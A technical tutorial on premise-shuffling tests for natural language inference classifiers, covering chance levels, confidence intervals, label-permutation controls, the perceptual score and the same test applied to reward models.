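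McKenna and colleagues wanted to find out whether the models answered from memory instead of from the premise. They asked each model, with no premise, whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, and called the hypothesis attested if the model answered "true". On the random-premise pairs, false "entail" answers were 1.9 times as likely for attested hypotheses as for others with LLaMA-65B, 2.2 times with GPT-3.5 and 2.0 times with PaLM-540B. These ratios are more reliable than the raw error rates. If accidental entailments are equally common in both groups, they push the ratio toward 1, so the real effect would be larger.

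Those three models are long out of date. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, repeated the random-premise task with newer ones and measured the effect as a difference:

P("entail" | hypothesis attested) − P("entail" | hypothesis not attested).

| Model | Standard prompt | With step-by-step reasoning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
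| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 |

*Differences in percentage points. A model that did not depend on memory would score zero.*

The fine-tuning used valid inferences about invented facts, where memory does not help, such as inferring "Steve Jobs died in London" from "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London". It reduced the effect by more than half in every model. The differences can't be compared with the 2023 ratios, because a rate that doubles may have gone from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. All four models are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the figures don't show how large the effect is today.

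A wrong "entail" answer does not prove that the model ignored the premise. In another version of the task, McKenna and colleagues replaced the entities with placeholders such as "location X", which left the models almost nothing to remember. False "entail" answers were then 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely when the premise's predicate was rarer in print than the hypothesis's as when it was more common. This suggests that the models were comparing how common the two predicates were, although a preference for common words in the hypothesis could produce some of the same pattern. Comparing frequencies often works because specific words tend to be rarer than the general words they entail, as with "whisper" and "talk". Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found that fine-tuning on NLI data makes models rely on this comparison more.

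A classifier that never answers "entailment" gets a perfect score under the new labels, so it is best to use the old labels as well. From the saved predictions, the tester can count how often the classifier gave each answer for each old label. The overall share of "entailment" answers is the error rate under the new labels. If that share is clearly higher for hypotheses whose old label was entailment than for the others, the wording of the hypothesis is influencing the answers, much as attestation did in the random-premise task.

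### Pairs unlike anything in training

Whichever labels the tester uses, random pairs may be so unlike the training data that the classifier's answers reveal little about how it treats real pairs. *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) raises this objection to permutation importance in general. It gives the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. Permuting pregnancy makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men. The training data contains no similar cases, so these predictions depend on how that type of model extrapolates.

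Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the problem on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten variables plus a little noise. Five variables had equal weights, and two of those five were strongly correlated. Permutation importance should have ranked the five equally. For random forests and neural networks, it ranked the correlated two above the other three, and often above a variable with a larger weight. Linear models gave the right ranking, as expected when the true relation is linear. In a simpler simulation with two correlated variables, they trained 100 small neural networks and found that the networks' predictions differed much more from one another in regions without data.

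Premises and hypotheses depend on each other because they share a topic. The problem may be even worse for text than in the simulations, because nearly every random pair of captions combines two unrelated scenes, while many of the simulations' permuted points still fell among real ones.

In these simulations, extrapolation made the permuted variable look too important. Premise shuffling could similarly cause a large drop in accuracy that exaggerates how much the classifier uses the premise on real pairs. For example, a classifier might rely on cues in the hypothesis whenever the sentences share a topic, and answer "contradiction" whenever they don't. Its accuracy would fall to chance on the shuffled pairs, even though it hardly compares the sentences in real pairs.

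Hooker and Mentch recommend either retraining the model without the variable's information, which again would test a different classifier, or permuting the variable conditionally, so that its new values fit the other variables. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, offer three ways to stay close to the real data:

- **Shuffling residuals.** Convert each variable to a normal scale according to its rank, predict it from the other variables, and shuffle only the prediction errors. Then add the errors back and return to the original scale.
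- **Knockoffs.** On the same normal scale, generate artificial copies of the variables that imitate their joint distribution, and use these as the replacement values.
- **Small steps.** Move a variable only between the two ends of a narrow interval around its observed value, and record how much the prediction changes.

They prove that the first method's new points follow the same distribution as the originals if a Gaussian copula (in effect, a set of correlated normal variables) describes how the variables depend on one another.

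None of these methods works directly on sentences, which have no ranks, prediction errors or narrow intervals. Their aim still applies, though, and here it means replacing the premise with one that could plausibly have come with the hypothesis. Topic-matched re-pairing is a rough attempt at this.

For premise shuffling, however, a perfect version of this remedy would create a new problem. Suppose the tester could draw a new premise from exactly the distribution of premises that go with hypothesis H. The new pairs would look just like real ones, and their correct labels would follow P(y | H), as the old labels did. The old and new labels would then agree with probability

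Σ_y P(y | H)².

If a hypothesis reveals nothing about its label, the chance that the old label is still correct after re-pairing is 1/3. If the hypothesis is labeled contradiction 80% of the time and each of the other labels 10% of the time, the chance is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. A perfect classifier would therefore score above chance on a dataset with artifacts, even though it compared the sentences every time. Fully random re-pairing avoids this problem because the new premise is unrelated to the old label, but it produces less realistic pairs.

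A tester who sticks with random re-pairing can still check how unusual the shuffled pairs are. SNLI contains some original pairs with almost no words in common, like the race car and the lonely road. If the classifier is accurate on original pairs with word overlap as low as that of the shuffled pairs, low overlap alone probably does not explain its behavior on the shuffled ones.

### When a classifier should handle unrelated pairs

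Kovatchev and Taulé argue that an NLI system should be able to label unrelated pairs, so they included some in their corpus. On this view, a lack of similar training data does not excuse a system that mislabels unrelated pairs. A person who reads two unrelated sentences can see at once that neither shows whether the other is true.

The strength of this argument depends on where the classifier will be used. In fact verification, a search system retrieves passages for each claim, and many are unrelated to it. When Chen and colleagues retrieved ten Wikipedia passages per claim, most were not about the person, thing or event in the claim. A classifier used this way routinely receives unrelated pairs, and a false "contradiction" could lead someone to reject a true claim. Its behavior on shuffled pairs then matters in its own right, and the extrapolation objection is much less convincing. The argument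 is much weaker for a classifier that will only compare two descriptions of the same scene.

Even in fact verification, "neutral" is not always the correct label for a mismatched pair. One RefNLI pair matches the claim that Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001 with a retrieved sentence in which an unnamed "he" made his in 2009. The pair is a contradiction if "he" is Khan and neutral if not. Chen and colleagues marked 135 of their 1,143 pairs as ambiguous for reasons like this and did not expect models to label them correctly.

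Where the argument holds, it supports scoring against new labels. Shuffled accuracy, which is scored against the old labels, still doesn't measure correctness. A classifier that handled unrelated pairs as Kovatchev and Taulé want would answer "neutral" almost every time and match only about a third of SNLI's old labels.

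## Working out the chance level and the margin of error

The chance level is the accuracy to expect if the classifier's predictions were statistically independent of the labels. It depends on how common each label is and how often the classifier predicts it, so a shuffled accuracy of 40% can be well above chance on one dataset, while 68% is exactly at chance on another.

### The chance level

Let P(y) be the share of shuffled examples whose original label is y, and Q(y) the share for which the classifier predicts y. If labels and predictions are independent, both are y with probability P(y)Q(y). A prediction counts as correct when the two match, so

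chance level = Σ_y P(y)Q(y).

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, uses the same formula for the probability of being right by luck.

With three equally common labels, every P(y) is 1/3 and the sum becomes 1/3 × (Q(entailment) + Q(neutral) + Q(contradiction)). The three shares of predictions add up to 1, so the chance level is 1/3 whatever the classifier's default label is. If some labels are slightly more common than others, the chance level lies between the shares of the rarest and most common labels.

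When the labels are very unequal, the predictions matter a great deal. Suppose a fact-verification dataset has 80% supported claims and 20% refuted ones:

| Predictions on the shuffled set | Calculation | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 80% supported, 20% refuted | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 | 68% |
| 50% supported, 50% refuted | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 | 50% |
| 10% supported, 90% refuted | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 | 26% |
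| always supported | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 | 80% |

The tester has to take Q from the shuffled set, because a classifier may label unrelated pairs quite differently from real ones. A classifier that answers "refuted" for 20% of the original pairs might do so for 90% of the shuffled ones. If its answers were then unrelated to the old labels, it would score about 26%. A tester who calculated chance from the original predictions would expect 68% and mistakenly conclude that the classifier had done much worse than chance.

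Always giving the most common label scores 80% here. This majority baseline is the highest chance level any classifier can have on the dataset, since a weighted average of the label shares can't exceed the largest share. Comparing a classifier with this baseline shows whether it does better than a constant answer, but is the wrong test of whether its predictions are related to the labels. A classifier with an 80/20 split of predictions and an accuracy of 74% is six points below the majority baseline but six points above its own chance level, so its predictions carry information about the labels. LXMERT, the visual question answering model that Gat and colleagues tested, scored four points below the majority baseline when given the wrong questions. But because it gave a variety of answers, its own chance level was probably below the baseline too, and it may still have used some information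 from the images.

### Why chance accuracy does not prove independence

The gap between accuracy and chance has a simple statistical meaning. For two yes/no variables, the covariance is the probability that both are "yes" minus the product of their separate probabilities. Applied to "the label is y" and "the prediction is y", this gives

Cov_y = Pr(label is y and prediction is y) − P(y)Q(y).

Adding up the first terms over all labels gives the accuracy, and adding up the second terms gives the chance level. Therefore

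shuffled accuracy − chance level = Σ_y Cov_y.

The sum of covariances is the numerator of the multiclass correlation coefficient defined in *Weighted MCC* (Cortez and Krishnamoorthy, 2025). Opitz writes this numerator as accuracy minus chance. Cohen's kappa, another common way to rescale that difference, has the same numerator.

With two labels, the two covariances are always equal, so if they sum to zero, both are zero. For yes/no variables, zero covariance is equivalent to independence, as *Proper Correlation Coefficients for Nominal Random Variables* (2025) notes. With three labels, a positive covariance for one label can cancel negative ones for the others, so a total of zero doesn't imply independence. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) wrongly treats a kappa of 0 as total independence in the multiclass case too.

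Here is an invented result for 900 shuffled examples:

| Original label | Predicted entailment | Predicted neutral | Predicted contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | 60 | 180 | 60 |
| neutral | 180 | 60 | 60 |
| contradiction | 60 | 60 | 180 |

The classifier matches 300 of the 900 old labels, exactly one third. If the predictions were independent of the labels, every cell would hold about 100 examples. Instead, the classifier predicts "contradiction" three times as often for hypotheses written as contradictions as for the others. The covariance is +0.089 for contradiction and −0.044 for each of the other two labels, and the three sum to zero.

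Even three separate zeros would not be enough. A classifier could get a third of each label right and make one consistent mistake on the rest, calling entailments neutral, neutral pairs contradictions, and contradictions entailments. Every covariance would be zero, although the old label would tell you a lot about the prediction. The tester should therefore look at the whole table of labels against predictions and run a test of independence on it, such as a chi-square test. (Opposite effects in different groups of examples can also cancel, and a table that pools the groups may hide them.)

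### Margins of error

A shuffled accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of examples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formulas for a score *s* on *n* independent examples:

standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n), 95% margin = 1.96 × standard error.

At an accuracy of 1/3, the margin is about 0.92/√n.

| Examples | 95% margin, either way |
|---|---|
| 300 | 5.3 points |
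| 1,000 | 2.9 points |
| 2,100 | 2.0 points |
| 9,824 (SNLI's test set) | 0.9 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. On a test set of SNLI's size, the 40.5% that Tan and colleagues measured for ESIM is about seven points above chance, with a margin of one point. On 300 examples, the same score would be barely outside the margin.

These formulas assume a reasonably large sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that such intervals can fail with fewer than a few hundred examples. *evalci* (2026), a small Python library, calculates confidence intervals from a table of per-example results.

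**More shuffles.** Running more shuffles seems a cheap way to get a narrower margin, but it helps only up to a point. Miller analyzes the similar case of asking a language model the same question several times. He splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from which questions are in the test and a part that comes from random variation in the answers. For *n* hypotheses and *K* shuffles this becomes

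variance of shuffled accuracy ≈ (variance between hypotheses + variance from the premise draw / K) / n.

The first part reflects how much hypotheses differ in their average score over all possible new premises. More shuffles don't change it. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second answer per question cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of extra answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

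A classifier that uses only the hypothesis gives the same answers on every shuffle, so extra shuffles add no information. A tester who treated five shuffles of 300 examples as 1,500 independent results would report a margin of error of 2.4 points when the true one is still 5.3. The spread between shuffles is not a margin of error either, since for this classifier it would be zero even on a test set of thirty examples. The tester should instead average each hypothesis's score over the shuffles and then compute the standard error across hypotheses.

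**Shared premises.** The examples are often not independent. In SNLI, one worker wrote all three hypotheses for a caption, so they share a topic and a writing style, even after the shuffle replaces their premise. Ignoring such grouping can make the standard error much too small. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller's standard error was 0.44 points when he ignored the grouping and 1.34 when he allowed for it.

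SNLI's groups are much smaller. If the classifier always got all three hypotheses in a group right or all three wrong, there would be only a third as many independent observations, and the margin would grow by a factor of √3, from 0.9 to 1.6 points. Grouping can also shrink the margin. A classifier that always answers "contradiction" gets exactly one hypothesis right in each complete group of three, so its accuracy is one third in any sample of such groups. Its true margin is zero, but the usual formula would still give 0.9 points.

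A clustered bootstrap handles both cases:

1. Put all hypotheses that were written for the same premise into one group. If several premises describe the same photo, group by photo.
2. Draw groups at random with replacement until there are as many as in the test set. Take every hypothesis in a drawn group, with its saved predictions.
3. Compute the shuffled accuracy, the chance level and the difference between them.
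4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, where a formula for clustered standard errors is enough. The bootstrap is useful here because it recomputes the chance level for each resample. With unequal labels, the chance level is also an estimate, because Q comes from the same limited set of predictions. However, the bootstrap needs enough groups, and 300 SNLI examples contain only about 100.

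**Showing that a score is close to chance.** Suppose a classifier scores 36% on 300 shuffled examples. Its interval runs from 30.6% to 41.4% and includes one third, so the score is not significantly above chance. But the interval also includes ESIM's score of 40.5%, which on a large test set is clear evidence that the classifier uses the hypothesis. The classifier in this example may therefore rely on the hypothesis a fair amount or not at all. If the test set is small enough, almost no classifier will score significantly above chance.

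To claim that a score is near chance, the tester needs an equivalence test. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference from chance they are willing to ignore. If the margin is two points, the usual version of the test requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between 31.3% and 35.3%. With 9,824 examples, the interval extends 0.8 points either way, so any score within about 1.2 points of chance passes. With 300 examples, it extends 4.5 points, and no score near one third can pass. Even a score of exactly one third requires at least 1,500 examples to pass, before any allowance for shared premises.

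The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the score, because afterward it is easy to pick one just wide enough for the result. The test measures only accuracy, so a classifier like the one in the invented table would pass it easily.

### Controls that have to score at chance

Some controls resemble premise shuffling but randomize the labels. Suppose the tester gives every example a label drawn evenly from *k* possibilities, without regard to the input, and scores a finished classifier against these labels. Whatever the classifier predicts, the random label agrees with it one time in *k*:

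Σ_y Q(y) × 1/k = 1/k.

This is equally true of a perfect classifier and one that reads only the hypothesis. A score near 1/k is therefore useful only for checking the scoring code, not for learning how the classifier works.

To test whether a shuffled accuracy is above chance, the tester can randomly permute the labels among the saved predictions a thousand times and count how often the resulting accuracy is at least as high as with the real labels. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes two versions of this test. Permuting the labels for a fixed classifier tests whether that classifier beats chance, while retraining on each set of permuted labels tests whether any classifier can learn to.

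Two recent papers instead treat a chance score on randomized labels as evidence that a classifier doesn't use shortcuts.

**Random claims.** In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small language models to write a short explanation followed by a claim that a program can check. They also trained a simple classifier, the consistency head, to predict the correct claim from the model's internal activations over the explanation. On an artificial task with eight possible claims, most of these heads were 100% accurate. They could have done this by memorizing the stock phrases in the explanations.

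As a control, Ananthula and Kumarappan paired each explanation with a claim drawn at random from the eight. The heads' accuracy fell to between 8.6% and 17.2%, around the chance level of 12.5%. The researchers argue that accuracy would have stayed high if the heads had memorized phrases, and conclude that the heads use the content.

A score near 12.5% doesn't rule out memorization. A head that reads only the explanation makes the same prediction whichever claim the experimenters draw, and a random claim matches that prediction one time in eight, so even a head that had memorized every stock phrase would score about 12.5%. Memorization would have kept the score high only if the correct claim had stayed with the explanation, as the label stays with the hypothesis in premise shuffling.

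The reported results support this. In the smallest experiment, a model trained without the extra objective scored 3.9% on the real pairs and 11.7% on the random ones. A model with a perfect head scored 10.2% on the random pairs, so the control barely distinguished the two models. In a larger experiment, three differently trained heads, all perfect on the real pairs, each scored exactly 12.89% (33 out of 256) on the control. Perfect heads all predict the correct claim, so this figure is almost certainly the share of random draws that happened to pick the correct claim. Some heads also took the claim itself as input, and for those the control might have revealed copying, but not memorized phrases. Testing the heads on explanations in entirely new wording would have been a more direct check.

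Another experiment in the same paper could have detected a shortcut. Ananthula and Kumarappan kept each FEVER claim fixed and swapped in evidence that called for a different label. A head that ignored the evidence would have kept its old answer. The head that read only the evidence gave the new label in 46% of cases and the old one in 23%. The head that read the whole input gave the new label in 34% of cases and the old one in 45%, which suggests that it relied on the claim. It was also more accurate on ordinary examples, at 84% compared with 44%, so ordinary accuracy would have favored the head that was less sensitive to evidence.

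**Permuted labels with retraining.** *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (Gawin, 2025) studied whether BERT, an early pretrained language model, represents the relation between two concepts. The dataset had 3,600 pairs, divided equally among category relations (dog and animal), part-whole relations (wheel and car) and functional relations (stove and cooking). A simple classifier trained on BERT's representations of the pairs was right 79% of the time, and a fine-tuned BERT was right 90% of the time.

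For the control, Gawin trained a classifier on labels randomly permuted across the pairs. Its accuracy was about one third. Gawin takes this to confirm that the accuracy with the real labels does not come from the geometry of the representations, label bias or data leakage.

Retraining makes this control somewhat more informative than the random claims. If test examples had accidentally ended up in the training set, a classifier could have memorized their permuted labels and scored above chance. Unequal label frequencies could also have raised the score, but the three relations were equally common by design.

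The label-permutation control can't detect a shortcut that links words to relations. If "animal" nearly always appears in category pairs, for example, a classifier can give the right answer without using the other concept. Permuting the labels breaks the link between "animal" and the category label along with every other link between inputs and labels, so the classifier would score one third whether or not the original data contained the shortcut. To look for the shortcut, one could train a classifier on a single concept from each pair, or shuffle one concept and leave the label with the other.

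**Permuting by group.** Randomizing labels can expose a shortcut if it leaves the shortcut in place. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis, 2026) presents such a test for biomedical data, where thousands of images may come from only ten bacterial strains. Every image of a strain has the same label, so a classifier can succeed by recognizing the strain instead of the property of interest. The test permutes the labels between strains, so that all images of a strain still share a label, and retrains the classifier. A classifier that recognizes strains can learn the false labels as easily as the true ones.

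They tried this on handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. The classifier got 98.5% accuracy, but it did about as well when they assigned the ten digits to the two classes at random, because it had learned to recognize each digit. About 91% of the random assignments gave an accuracy at least as high as the real one. After they rotated all digits of one class by 45 degrees, which gave the classes a real difference, that share fell to 0.8%. The test is weak when there are few groups. One of their bacterial datasets allowed only ten different assignments, so the p-value could not fall below 0.10.

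**Permuting right and wrong answers.** Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, developed a permutation test for word cues in SNLI. For each label, they picked the 50 words most strongly associated with it in the training data, such as "nobody" for contradiction. They then compared a classifier's accuracy on test examples where such a word appears with its usual label with its accuracy on those where the word appears with a different label. To see how large a difference could arise by chance, they permuted which examples counted as correctly answered and kept the words and labels fixed.

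A classifier that relies on the cues should do better on the examples with the usual label. The three versions of RoBERTa trained on SNLI all did, with p-values of at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, but as with the easy and hard parts of SNLI, the two sets may also differ in how hard they are to judge from both sentences.

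## What accuracy above chance shows

Accuracy clearly above chance after shuffling proves that the classifier uses the hypothesis. If shuffling changes even one prediction, that proves it uses the premise. A classifier can use both, and it is harder to work out how much it depends on each sentence in unshuffled pairs.

### Two proofs

A classifier f ignores the hypothesis H if its prediction depends only on the premise P, so that f(P, H) = g(P) for some function g. Otherwise it uses the hypothesis. Similarly, a classifier ignores the premise if f(P, H) = h(H) for some function h.

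Suppose a classifier ignores the hypothesis. A random permutation is equally likely to put each of the n premises in any of the n rows, so the expected shuffled accuracy is an average over every combination of a premise and a label:

(1/n²) × Σ_i Σ_j [g(P_j) = y_i] = Σ_y P(y)Q(y).

The square bracket is 1 if the prediction for premise *j* matches the label in row *i*, and 0 if not. The right-hand side is the chance level. Apart from sampling error, a classifier that ignores the hypothesis therefore scores at chance, so one that scores clearly higher must use the hypothesis. (Excluding own-premise matches changes the expected score by a negligible amount in a large test set.)

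The proof requires the new premise to carry no information about the label. Random re-pairing ensures this, but within-label re-pairing does not. The classifier that Saxon and colleagues trained on FEVER premises alone, without the claims, would still score well above chance after within-label re-pairing.

Random re-pairing also makes the new premise unrelated to the hypothesis, so any information in the prediction about the original label must come from the hypothesis. A score above chance therefore also proves that the hypotheses in the test set contain information about their labels. This conclusion holds only if no hypothesis keeps its original premise.

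If a classifier ignores the premise, its prediction depends only on the hypothesis, so replacing the premise can't change the prediction. One changed prediction therefore proves that a deterministic classifier uses the premise, without any labels, chance level or margin of error. Rounding differences between runs can change a prediction when two labels are almost tied, so the tester should run the original pairs twice and check that the predictions are identical. A changed prediction also doesn't show that the classifier compared the two sentences, since it may have reacted only to the length of the new premise.

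The share of examples whose predicted label changes is the flip rate. To relate it to accuracy, let

- a = the share of examples that the classifier gets right before the shuffle and wrong after it,
- b = the share it gets wrong before and right after,
- c = the share it gets wrong both times, with two different labels.

Then

drop in accuracy = a − b,
flip rate = a + b + c = drop in accuracy + 2b + c.

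The flip rate is therefore at least as large as the drop in accuracy, and it can be much larger. If a and b are equal, accuracy stays the same no matter how many predictions change.

### An early result on SNLI

The SNLI scores that Tan and colleagues reported for ESIM and their simpler network, an LSTM sentence encoder, allow both inferences.

| Classifier | Original accuracy | Shuffled accuracy | Possible flip rate |
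|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88% | 40.5% | 47.5% to 71.5% |
| LSTM sentence encoder | 70% | 50% | 20% to 80% |
| Hypothesis-only | 64% | 64% | 0% |

*The last column follows from the two accuracies. The hypothesis-only classifier never reads a premise, so the shuffle can't affect it.*

Both two-sentence classifiers scored well above one third on the shuffled pairs, so both use the hypothesis. Both also lost accuracy, so some of their predictions changed and they use the premise too. The two accuracies are consistent with a wide range of flip rates, and the LSTM may even have changed more of its predictions than ESIM did. Checking this requires the saved predictions.

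The two classifiers combine the sentences at different stages. An LSTM is a network that reads a sentence word by word, updating an internal state. The sentence encoder passes on only one vector per sentence, while ESIM keeps the state for each word and compares these states across the two sentences, so it can match "sleeping" in the hypothesis with "inspects" in the premise. Tan and colleagues expected the sentence encoder to pick up superficial cues more readily because its design doesn't force the two sentences to interact. They take its higher shuffled accuracy as a hint that it relies more on the hypothesis.

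The original accuracies support the same conclusion. With the correct premises, the LSTM scored only six points more than the hypothesis-only classifier, while ESIM scored 24 points more. But the LSTM did use the premise. With the wrong premises, it scored 14 points less than the hypothesis-only classifier, probably because those premises caused errors on many hypotheses that it could have classified from their cues.

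Tan and colleagues argue that a model that used no correlations in the hypothesis would score about 33% on the shuffled pairs. That figure is exact for a classifier that ignores the hypothesis, but only approximate for one that compares the sentences perfectly, because some hypotheses, such as "There are people", are so general that a random caption may entail them. Workers mostly wrote such sentences as entailments.

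Suppose random captions entail 6% of the hypotheses written as entailments and 1% of the others, and a perfect classifier labels all other pairs neutral. After shuffling, it matches the original label for 6% of the entailments, 99% of the neutral hypotheses and none of the contradictions, which averages to 35%. On a test set of SNLI's size, that is significantly above the 33% expected by chance, even though the classifier didn't rely on the hypothesis alone.

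For this effect alone to produce ESIM's 40.5%, the five-point gap between 6% and 1% would have to be about 22 points, and for the LSTM's 50% it would have to be 50 points. SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe the same photo may add to the effect, since "the man is sleeping" contradicts almost any caption about a man doing something else. Part of ESIM's seven points above chance could therefore come from correctly comparing the two sentences, but the LSTM's 17 points are much harder to explain without shortcuts.

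A classifier that scores 33% on shuffled pairs may still rely on cues in real pairs, because it may give unrelated pairs its default label.

Tan and colleagues also tried to remove the cues from the training data. They trained a simple classifier on the word pairs in the hypotheses, deleted the training example whose label it predicted most easily, updated the classifier, and repeated this until they had deleted a fifth of the data. As a control, they deleted a fifth at random.

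| Training data | Hypothesis-only accuracy | ESIM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 64% | 88% |
| A fifth deleted at random | 59% | 87% |
| Most predictable fifth deleted | 56% | 85% |

Deleting the most predictable examples lowered ESIM's accuracy by only two points more than deleting random ones. The deleted examples therefore contributed little to its accuracy, though the hypothesis-only score of 56% shows that many cues remained. Running the shuffle on the retrained ESIM would have shown whether it relied less on such cues.

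### The perceptual score

To compare classifiers, Gat and colleagues turned the drop in accuracy into what they call the perceptual score:

perceptual score = (original accuracy − shuffled accuracy) / Z.

Z is a scaling factor with two recommended versions. Model normalization divides by the classifier's original accuracy. Task normalization divides by 1 minus the majority baseline's accuracy, which is the most any classifier could gain over a constant answer. Without scaling, if two classifiers fall to the same accuracy, the one that started higher gets a higher score.

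For the premise in SNLI, the first version gives

- ESIM: (88 − 40.5) / 88 = 54%
- LSTM: (70 − 50) / 70 = 29%.

With a majority baseline of one third, task normalization gives 71% and 30%.

Model normalization removes only part of the influence of accuracy that Gat and colleagues intend it to remove. A classifier that starts at 88% and falls all the way to one third gets a score of 62%, while one that starts at 70% gets 52%. In one of their artificial datasets, the label depended only on whether two inputs had the same sign, and a neural network got it right every time. When they permuted either input, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. The model-normalized score was therefore only 50%, even though the network depended completely on each input.

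A third option is to divide the drop in accuracy by how far the classifier's original accuracy was above chance. The result is 100% for any classifier that falls exactly to chance. ESIM lost 87% of its accuracy above chance, and the LSTM lost 55%.

The choice of version matters most when a strong model is compared with a weak one. Gat and colleagues permuted the images for LXMERT and LMH, a model whose training discourages guessing common answers. The last column below is calculated from their accuracies, using the majority baseline in place of chance.

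| Model and questions | Original accuracy | Accuracy with wrong images | Drop / original accuracy | Drop / room above majority | Drop / lead over majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, all | 69.0% | 36.5% | 47% | 47% | 87% |
| LMH, all | 54.3% | 27.9% | 49% | 39% | 115% |
| LXMERT, yes/no | 85.3% | 64.6% | 24% | 41% | 58% |
| LMH, yes/no | 60.2% | 50.8% | 16% | 19% | 88% |

Across all questions, LXMERT appears to use the image more than LMH under task normalization and slightly less under model normalization. On yes/no questions, both published normalizations give LXMERT a much higher score. But LMH started only 11 points above the majority baseline, so it had little accuracy to lose, and its low score mostly reflects how poorly it answered these questions. The 115% arises because LMH fell below the majority baseline, which is higher than its own chance level. A tester with the saved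 predictions should use that chance level instead of the majority baseline.

Such comparisons are safer when the classifiers have similar original accuracy. A report should always include the raw accuracies with the score, because very different results can produce the same percentage.

A small drop in accuracy is also a reason to look for the cue the model may be using instead. In SocialIQ, a model judges whether an answer to a question about a video is correct. Permuting the videos lowered the baseline model's accuracy from 64.8% to 63.8%, still well above the majority baseline of 57.1%. Gat and colleagues noticed that correct answers tended to sound positive and wrong ones negative. They ran an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier on the answers, without training it on SocialIQ, and it reached 66.7%, higher than the baseline model's accuracy with the original videos.

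Gat and colleagues also investigated why CSS's accuracy on yes/no questions hardly changed with the wrong images. CSS adds training examples in which parts of the image or question are masked and the answer is different, which changes how common each answer is in training. It said yes to 99% of the questions that began with "do", and yes was the correct answer to nearly all of those questions in the test set. To check whether the answer frequencies were responsible, they trained LMH with CSS's mix of answers but left the images and questions unaltered. LMH's accuracy on the whole test set rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, close to CSS's 57.9%.

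### Falling back on the hypothesis

ESIM's shuffled accuracy is 46% of its original accuracy. A classifier may treat real pairs and shuffled pairs differently, so this ratio doesn't show that ESIM got 46% of its correct answers from the hypothesis alone.

A classifier could compare the two sentences whenever they describe the same scene and use cues in the hypothesis only when the premise doesn't help. It might score 90% on real pairs, where it always compares the sentences, and 65% on shuffled pairs, where it falls back on the cues. Dividing the shuffled score by the real score gives 72%, even though none of its answers on real pairs came from the hypothesis alone.

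Falling back on the hypothesis is a reasonable strategy when the premises are shuffled. Training rewards a classifier for estimating P(y | P, H), the probability of each label given both sentences. If the premise gives no information about the label, the best estimate is P(y | H), which is what a hypothesis-only classifier learns. A person labeling a mismatched pair who knew how workers had written the hypotheses would also do best to guess from the hypothesis's wording.

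Shuffled accuracy can also understate how much a classifier relies on cues in the hypothesis, if the classifier gives unrelated pairs its default label. It is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of original answers that came from the hypothesis alone.

This weakens the comparison between ESIM and the LSTM. ESIM compares individual words, so it may be better at detecting that two captions are unrelated, and may then predict "contradiction". The LSTM may fail to detect the mismatch and use the cues. That would explain their accuracies on shuffled pairs even if both models relied on the cues equally often in real pairs. Tests that keep the pairs realistic, such as editing the premise to change the correct label, are better for checking whether they do.

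### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's response to a prompt. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer, then use it to train a language model or to pick the best of several responses. The prompt corresponds to the premise and the response to the hypothesis. The equivalent of premise shuffling is to give both responses the same wrong prompt and check whether the preferred one still scores higher.

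Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that the usual training does little to make a reward model use the prompt. The model only has to widen the gap r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), where x is the prompt, y₁ the preferred response and y₂ the rejected one. Different examples usually contain different responses, so the model can widen each gap from the responses alone.

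Replacing the prompts with random others left the reward gaps of the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B centered on their original values. This shows that the model uses the responses. The result is weaker evidence about new data, because both datasets were part of the model's training data and it may have memorized which responses people preferred.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested whether reward models use the prompt. They scored responses from HelpSteer2, a collection of rated responses, each under its own prompt and four random others. In seven reward models, the response's own prompt gave the highest score in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with 20% by chance.

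Some prompts might raise the score of any response, so they repeated the test with one fixed, polite reply in place of every response. The original prompt then won only 19% to 21% of the time. The high figures therefore depend on the match between prompt and response. (This check was less clean when the alternatives were three related tasks instead of random prompts. For two of the models, the original prompt still won 43% and 47% of the time with the fixed reply, compared with 25% by chance.)

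The two papers tested different models, but both results could be true of a single model. If a wrong prompt lowers the scores of both responses by the same amount, the model is using the prompt, but the gap between the scores doesn't change, and neither does the predicted preference. A flip rate of zero therefore doesn't show that a model ignores an input. The proof about changed predictions applies to any output of a deterministic model, so a change in a score or a label's probability is enough to show that the model uses the input.

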